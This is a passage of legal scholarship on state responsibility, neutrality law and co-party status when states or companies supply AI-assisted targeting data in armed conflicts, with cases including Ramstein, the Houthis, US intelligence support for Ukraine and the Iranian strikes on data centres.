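The Ramstein case is closer to AI targeting support because it concerned data. The United States sent control signals for drones over Yemen by cable to its base at Ramstein in Germany, and from there by satellite to the aircraft (GPIL, *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*, 2021). Yemeni plaintiffs whose relatives had died in a strike argued that Germany had to intervene. In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court held, under the right to life in Germany's constitution, that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad if there is a sufficient link to the German state and a serious risk of systematic violations of IHL or of human rights law protecting life. It found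 no such risk and rejected the claim.

The same court later dismissed a complaint by a man from Gaza about German tank parts because he lacked standing. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026) reports that the court held that Germany's legal framework for exports already satisfied the general duty to protect. The article's two writers, who work for an organisation that supported the claimants in both cases, object that a framework protects nobody unless the government applies it. Their objection fairly describes what due diligence would require under international law, whatever German constitutional law requires.

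### What a diligent state would do

The duty to prevent genocide is the best-developed model. In *Bosnian Genocide* the International Court of Justice held that the duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all lawful means reasonably available to it. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence those responsible, which depends in part on its political links with them and its distance from the events. A state cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. It breaches the duty only if genocide takes place.

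To apply this to a supplier, a legal adviser can ask, among other things, what the home state knew or should have known. A credible UN report puts the whole government on notice, even if the licensing office never saw it. Boutin accepts such constructive knowledge under Common Article 1. In her example, a state supplies AI-generated targets to a partner that attacks without proper human approval, and repeated targeting mistakes could make the supplying state aware of the problem.

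The adviser would next ask what power the state had over the company. A government usually has far more control over a firm on its territory than over a foreign army. It can demand records, require a licence or prohibit a service, but a company with staff and servers in several countries may be able to move the work abroad.

Which measures are reasonable depends on the product. A state can have a live service suspended, and Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli unit shows that a supplier can do this during a war. Software already running on the belligerent's own computers is harder to recall, but the state can block updates and technical support. The state might first ask what caused the violations, then require the company to exclude the kind of target involved, and suspend the service if that fails. In the Ramstein litigation, the 2019 judgment reproduced in the ICRC's *Germany,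 Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen* required Germany to satisfy itself about the general practice of US drone operations in the plaintiffs' region, but not to close the base to them. A higher court overturned the judgment in 2020, but the 2019 approach is still useful because a state that checks a general practice doesn't need to predict which strike will be unlawful.

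The genocide model cannot simply be applied to every violation of IHL. The court said in 2007 that duties to prevent vary with the wording of each treaty and the acts concerned, and that it was not setting a general standard. The Genocide Convention expressly requires states to prevent genocide, while Common Article 1 does not use the word "prevent". Genocide is rare and exceptionally grave, but almost every large war includes some violations of IHL. A duty to use all reasonable means against each of them would apply to nearly every state all the time. The model is therefore most persuasive for serious and repeated violations, and for companies that the state can regulate directly.

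A state may face only modest consequences even if its failure to prevent a violation is proven. Bosnia received a declaration that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide but no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbian action would have averted the genocide. A company's home state could likewise argue that it owes no compensation if the belligerent would have found the target without the company's help.

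### Private supply under neutrality law

Neutrality law is much more lenient towards private trade. Under Article 7 of the fifth Hague Convention of 1907, a neutral state need not prevent exports to either side of arms or anything else useful to an army or fleet. Under Article 8, it need not restrict a belligerent's use of telegraph cables, telephone lines or wireless equipment, even if they belong to private companies. If it imposes restrictions, it must apply them impartially to both sides. The neutral government itself may not supply war material.

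Scholars dispute how far these rules cover satellite data and live intelligence. The argument for covering them is that imagery is plainly useful to an army, and a commercial satellite link resembles a telegraph line open to both belligerents. But the 1907 rules dealt with goods and the transmission of messages, not with a company that watches one side's forces and reports their positions to the other. Draft rules on air warfare from 1923 would have required a neutral state to try to prevent aerial observation of this kind from its jurisdiction. They never became binding, but they show that lawyers distinguished such observation from ordinary trade a century ago. Some scholars also argue that arms exports are no longer purely private when governments license them.

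In April 2025 the United States accused a Chinese company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, of supporting attacks by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. *US says Chinese satellite firm aiding attacks by Yemen's Houthis* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that a State Department spokeswoman gave no details at first but later referred to satellite imagery. In *INDOPACOM Legal Vigilance Update #28*, US military lawyer Santicola (2025) wrote that the Houthis had used the images to target US warships and merchant vessels in the Red Sea. The State Department said that China had continued to support the company after Washington raised the matter privately.

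Neutrality law is a poor basis for this complaint. It applies to wars between states, and the Houthis are an armed group that few governments recognise as the government of Yemen. Even in a war between states, China could argue that Article 7 did not require it to stop a private sale. In the quoted remarks, the State Department called China's claims to support peace empty but did not accuse it of breaching neutrality.

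Common Article 1 fits better, because it also applies to conflicts with armed groups, but it would cover only some of the attacks. A warship is a lawful target under IHL, so images that help the Houthis hit one do not contribute to a violation. Most merchant ships are civilian, and attacks on them generally are violations. China has ample power over a company on its territory, and if the allegations are true, the American approaches gave it notice. The outcome would then depend on whether the company's images contributed to attacks on civilian ships and on what China did after the warning. A separate UN Security Council embargo also obliges states to prevent the supply of arms and related military assistance to the Houthis. The case concerns imagery, but the legal questions would be much the same if the company had used AI to identify the ships.

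### The three cases under these duties

In case 1, these duties cover A's failure to reconsider the licence as well as any new approval. If A were diligent, it would respond to the UN report by finding out whether F's software contributed to the 30 unlawful strikes and making further updates conditional on changes. If A does this in good faith, it may meet its duty even if some violations continue. If it renews the licence without investigating, it risks responsibility under Milanovic's rule for later serious violations to which the software contributed, though that contribution remains hard to prove. Neutrality law probably does not require A to stop the sale.

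The case against A is strongest in case 2, where A sends the coordinates through F and knows that about 15 per cent of the strikes examined were unlawful. If knowing of a substantial risk is enough, A is probably responsible for contributing to later strikes that prove to be serious violations. If the violation must be more likely than not, A's responsibility depends on what it knew about the particular target. F's staff also act on A's instructions, so A must ensure that they respect IHL even on a narrow reading of Common Article 1. If neutrality law treats targeting data as war material, A also breaches it by supplying B, even if every strike is lawful. That breach would not settle whether A is a party to the war.

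In case 3, A gives no help, so the duty not to contribute does not apply, and the claim against A must rest on its failure to control F. A has read the report, F is within its jurisdiction, and A has taken no measures. On Roscini's reading, this inaction is probably a breach if F's coordinates contribute to further unlawful strikes that A could reasonably have tried to prevent. A could have required F to hand over its records, stop sending the kind of target that B attacks unlawfully, or suspend the service. The lack of a licensing requirement for targeting services would not excuse A, because A could create one.

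A's best defence is that Common Article 1 requires it to ensure only that F itself respects IHL, and that F has broken no rule by sending coordinates to an army that decides what to attack. This defence weakens if F's staff knowingly send the location of a working clinic, or if A knows that they do. Article 7 of the Hague Convention is a weaker defence, because it means only that neutrality law does not require A to stop F, and A's duties under IHL still apply. No international court has decided a case like this one. If A lost, it would be responsible for its own failure to act, not for B's strikes.

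## Testing whether the supplying state has become a party

A home state that has breached Article 16, Common Article 1 or neutrality law may still not be a party to the war. No treaty defines when a state that helps one side becomes a co-party, meaning a party that fights on the same side as another. Hundreds of treaty provisions refer to the parties to a conflict without defining them, and customary law has no express test either. In theory a state can become a party by declaring war, but states now rarely do. Lawyers therefore derive a test from the structure of IHL and the positions states took in past wars.

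### Direct connection and coordination

Wentker (2023), in *At war?*, proposes that a state becomes a party only if its contribution is directly connected to hostilities and the state coordinates that contribution with a party on the same side. Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne (2024), in *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law*, extend these criteria to armed groups and international organisations.

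Hostilities are the acts by which the parties harm each other. They include preparing and supporting attacks, but not the whole war effort. Supplying rifles or teaching soldiers to fire them does not count as hostilities, because only the later use of the rifles harms the enemy. Wentker acknowledges that there is no settled test of how direct the link between an act and the harm must be, but suggests asking whether the act harms the enemy in one step or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. The act need not be violent. In 2003 the United States counted Kuwait and Qatar as co-parties against Iraq because they let American forces attack from their territory, although neither had used force itself. Kuwait denied that it had allowed such attacks.

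Coordination distinguishes allies from states that merely fight the same enemy. The 2023 article emphasises whether each state helps decide how the coordinated operations are conducted. The 2024 paper requires only "some degree of cooperation or coordination", enough for the states' activities to build on one another. The difference matters for a supplier that sends targets but has no say in the operations that follow.

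Both criteria are met only if the state knows the relevant facts, including how its partner uses the help. A state whose partner has misled it about this use is not a co-party. But a state can become a co-party without intending to join the war or realising that it has done so. Article 16 instead requires knowledge of the circumstances that make the partner's act unlawful.

Wentker and colleagues argue that a state may become a party by sharing intelligence on a specific military target, because locating and verifying a target are steps in the attack on it. They think that such help would also involve significant cooperation. Sending the intelligence in real time strengthens the case for party status but is neither necessary nor sufficient. In their view, a state does not become a party through routine sharing, for example under a standing agreement, or by providing a useful assessment of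 the enemy's strength.

A state can become a party with its first qualifying contribution, though a regular pattern of contributions is easier to prove. It can also stop being a party without ending all its help, for instance by returning from targeting intelligence to general surveillance. Wentker would presume that a state remains a party until there is a visible and significant change, so that its status does not shift from week to week.

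### Three other views

The ICRC has a test of its own, the support-based approach, with four conditions:

- an armed conflict already exists on the territory where the outside power intervenes;
- the outside power takes actions related to the conduct of hostilities in that conflict;
- those actions support one of the parties;
- the outside power acts on an official decision to support that party.

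The ICRC designed this test for non-international conflicts, in which at least one side is an armed group, and other lawyers have suggested extending it to wars between states. The test would often give the same result as Wentker's criteria, because the ICRC explains the second condition as a direct impact on the enemy's ability to conduct hostilities. The fourth condition might exclude help that an intelligence officer gave without authority.

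Grignon's brief for the French military research institute IRSEM, *Co-belligerency or when does a State become a party* (2022), lists intelligence, money, weapons and training among the kinds of support that do not make a state a party. But she accepts that a state becomes a party if it takes part in planning and supervising another state's military operations, a standard she adapts from *Tadić*. Her list does not distinguish general intelligence from verified targets, and a note to the English version refers readers to Michael Schmitt's analysis of when sharing intelligence might make a state a party. She and Wentker therefore disagree less than it seems, though the difference would still matter for a state that sends coordinates but neither plans nor supervises the strikes.

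In *Legal arguments and political cost*, a response to the 2024 University of Birmingham paper, Orakhelashvili argues that a state cannot become a party without using force itself, though close assistance may make it responsible for its partner's violations. He objects that phrases such as "some degree" set no clear threshold, and he calls the paper "too dismissive" of jus ad bellum, the law on when a state may use force.

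The complaint about vagueness is fair, because Wentker and colleagues offer factors and examples but no threshold. The complaint about jus ad bellum is weaker, since they discuss it at length and conclude that it determines whether a state may fight, not whether it is a party. Keeping these questions separate ensures that IHL binds aggressors and defenders alike.

Orakhelashvili's own test also has a drawback. Two states could divide an attack so that one found and verified every target and the other fired, and only the second would owe the duties of a party. The first might be responsible for violations afterwards, but it would not have a party's duty to take precautions before the attack. The test's advantage is that a government would know when it had gone to war.

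### When software becomes targeting

These tests can be applied to AI, though none was written for it. Software that a belligerent runs on its own data resembles a weapon because it adds to the belligerent's general capability. The supplier's work during operations is harder to classify.

Checking the system's outputs is the clearest case of direct involvement. If the supplier's analysts confirm that a building flagged by the software is a command post, and the belligerent then bombs it, the analysts have verified a target, even if the belligerent's own copy of the software found it. Running the system on live drone video and sending back a list of targets is just as direct. Keeping the servers working without seeing or selecting the system's outputs is closer to maintenance.

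Whether tuning the software counts as part of a military operation depends on the tuning's purpose. Engineers who reduce false alarms in general are improving a capability, but if they retrain the software overnight to recognise the missile launchers that the belligerent plans to attack in the morning, their work is arguably part of that operation.

Many adjustments during a long campaign would fall between these examples. Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026), by Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, argues that a Palantir engineer who helps operate Maven in the campaign against Iran may be preparing an operation even without knowing which strikes will follow, while an engineer who works on the company's general AI infrastructure would not be. The article concerns when individual civilians lose their protection from attack, but it draws on the same ICRC guidance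 as Wentker's test of directness. Its reasoning should be applied to states with caution, because if a link to the campaign as a whole were enough, much ordinary technical support could make a state a party. That would be hard to reconcile with Wentker's exclusion of general capabilities.

A state can still have the required knowledge when the process is automated. If it connects its satellite analysis to a partner's strike cell, it knows how the partner will use the results, even if its officials do not see the individual coordinates. Coordination may be harder to show if the partner takes what it wants from a general feed. The work of a company's staff counts towards the home state's party status only if it is attributable to that state.

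### American intelligence for Ukraine

The most important recent state practice is American intelligence support for Ukraine, although public reports do not establish how much of the intelligence AI produced. In 2022, journalists reported that the United States uploaded intelligence to a portal that Ukraine could consult in real time. Some of it confirmed the locations of targets Ukraine had asked about, and some identified new targets. It reportedly helped Ukraine kill several Russian generals and sink the cruiser *Moskva*. Based on these reports, Wentker sees "a good case" that the United States met the conditions for co-party status, though he cautions that the facts are not fully known.

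Western governments said they would not take steps that made them parties to the conflict. The United States also denied sharing intelligence detailed enough "explicitly to target and kill Russian soldiers". A Russian official said Washington was "essentially coordinating and developing military operations" and thereby directly participating in military action against Russia. Wentker infers that the American and Russian governments both accept that targeting intelligence can make a state a party. The inference is plausible but only modestly supported, because the United States may have issued its denial to avoid escalation rather than to state a legal view.

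Later reports describe closer involvement. Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (March 2025) cited a New York Times report that CIA officers in Ukraine worked alongside Ukrainian colleagues to help identify targets. Washington had just paused much of its intelligence sharing, and the Daily Herald's *US pauses sharing intelligence Ukraine uses for strikes on Russia* reported that some Ukrainian missile operators no longer received the information they needed to hit targets inside Russia.

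That October, American officials told Reuters that the United States would give Ukraine intelligence on energy targets deep inside Russia (GDN Online, *Ukraine to get intelligence on energy targets*). Russia played down the plan, saying that the United States already sent Ukraine intelligence regularly (*U.S. to expand intelligence assistance to Ukraine*).

By August 2026, US intelligence sharing with Ukraine had returned to its level before the pause, according to a Politico report cited in Euromaidan Press' *US rebuilt full intelligence sharing with Ukraine*. The Atlantic reported that the sharing included "targeting packages" for strikes on Russian troops in Ukraine and on energy sites inside Russia, according to Military Times' *Everybody loves a winner* (2026). If that is accurate, the case for treating the United States as a co-party is stronger than in 2022.

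The position became less certain in October 2026, when CNN reported that Washington had threatened to suspend intelligence sharing unless Ukraine stopped its deep strikes on Russian energy sites (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine*, 2026). On 13 October President Trump said that the sharing continued (Ruberry, *US is still sharing intel with Kyiv, Trump says*, 2026), but a day later Ukrainian officials said that some key forms of it appeared to have stopped (Livingstone, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*, 2026). The threat shows that the United States has influence over Ukraine's choice of targets, but placing a condition on aid is not the same as joint planning. The targeting packages are better evidence of direct participation in hostilities.

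### Why complicity and party status come apart

Whether a state has breached Article 16 and whether it has become a party to the war are separate questions. A state that sells bombs to an army it knows will use them on hospitals may be complicit without being a party. A state can also be a party without being complicit in any unlawful attack, for example if its aircraft join its partner's in lawful raids on enemy tanks.

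A breach of neutrality does not make a state a party, although the American scholars Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith have argued that systematic or significant breaches can. Neutrality law was meant to contain wars, and turning every serious violator into a party would spread them. Wentker adds that the measures a belligerent could traditionally take against an offending neutral presuppose that the offender is still neutral. In the Iran–Iraq war, Kuwait reportedly opened its airspace to Iraqi combat aircraft and gave Iraq money and logistical help, but only Iran considered Kuwait a party.

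Party status exposes a state's soldiers to lawful attack and also gives the state duties to protect civilians. In a coordinated attack, a party must weigh the civilian harm expected from the whole attack, not only from its own part. Wentker and colleagues argue that it must also take feasible steps to help its partner spare civilians, such as sharing the locations of civilian buildings for verifying targets.

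Joining a war is not unlawful in itself. If one state attacks another and the victim asks for help, other states may join its defence with necessary and proportionate force. The aggressor has no right to attack them, because there is no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. If the aggressor bombs a helper's barracks, it may comply with IHL and still violate the UN Charter. A state that uses force on the aggressor's side acts unlawfully, and the victim may defend itself against that state too. Wentker argues that the Charter's prohibition applies to each act of force, in war as well as in peace, and so rejects some writers' view that only IHL governs the use of force between states already at war.

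### The company, its staff and its data centres

A company cannot be a party to a war between states. In a non-international conflict, any group can be a party if it is organised enough to conduct intense collective violence and apply the basic rules of IHL. Wentker and colleagues think certain corporations might qualify. A private military company with its own fighters is a plausible candidate, but a firm that only supplies software is not.

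The company's staff are normally civilians, who lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Völkerrechtsblog concludes that staff who operate systems such as Maven to provide real-time intelligence for specific operations would be taking a direct part, but most of Palantir's employees would not. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that an enemy might also try to treat staff who refine AI models used to identify military targets as direct participants. A building becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage.

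These issues arose in practice in early March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, possibly by striking something nearby. Banks and food-delivery services lost access to their systems. The Intercept (2026) called the strikes the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, reports that further Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's sites in Bahrain in March and April. Iran said the centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence activities, and on 31 March its Revolutionary Guards declared 18 American technology companies legitimate targets.

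Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* argues that Amazon's contracts with the US military could not justify Iran's strikes on the centres. A strike was lawful only if the centre was serving military operations at the time or was due to do so. A centre that ran military AI would be a lawful target, but one that had only trained a model before the war would not. There was no public evidence that any army used these centres, and an attacker in doubt must presume that a building is civilian. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) also cautions that the public record does not establish that the strikes were lawful.

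According to Just Security, Iran began an armed conflict with each of the two host states by bombarding its territory. Amazon's business did not make them parties. The same could happen to a company's home state that is outside a war. If another state bombed a data centre there that was processing targets, the bombing would start an armed conflict between the two states. The data centre might be a military objective, but the attacker would still need a right to use force against the home state.

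### The three cases on party status

In case 1, A is not a party. Its export licence lets B acquire a general capability, and B finds and selects its own targets. Even if F's engineers tuned the software for a particular attack, they would be acting for F, not A.

There is a strong argument that A is a party in case 2. A's satellites and F's staff, who work on A's instructions, provide verified coordinates for specific strikes, and A knows what B does with them. That is probably enough under the 2024 version of Wentker's criteria. The 2023 version leaves more room for argument about whether A has a role in B's decisions. A probably does if it chooses which 40 targets to send each day, but the argument is weaker if B picks the targets and A only confirms where they are. Grignon's view would also require A to help plan and supervise the strikes, and Orakhelashvili's would require A to use force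 itself. A's legal adviser should still plan on the basis that A is a party, which means checking whether a strike would harm civilians before sending its coordinates, and preparing for C to treat A's forces as targets. The 30 unlawful strikes in the UN report do not affect whether A is a party.

In case 3, B receives the same coordinates, but A is not a party because F's conduct is not attributable to A. That would change if A began to direct F's work or supplied the satellite data itself. F cannot be a party to this war either. Its staff may lose their protection from attack while they verify targets, and C could then attack them under IHL if they were working in B. If they were working in A, C would also need a right to use force against A.

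Suppose that in case 2 all of B's strikes comply with IHL, and that B is defending itself against an attack by C and has asked A for help. A is not complicit, because B has committed no wrongful act. A's party status does not change, since neither of Wentker's criteria depends on whether the strikes are lawful. C would not breach IHL merely by targeting A's soldiers, but it would breach the UN Charter by using any force against A. If B had started the war, its strikes would be unlawful uses of force even if each one complied with IHL, and A could be complicit in B's aggression.
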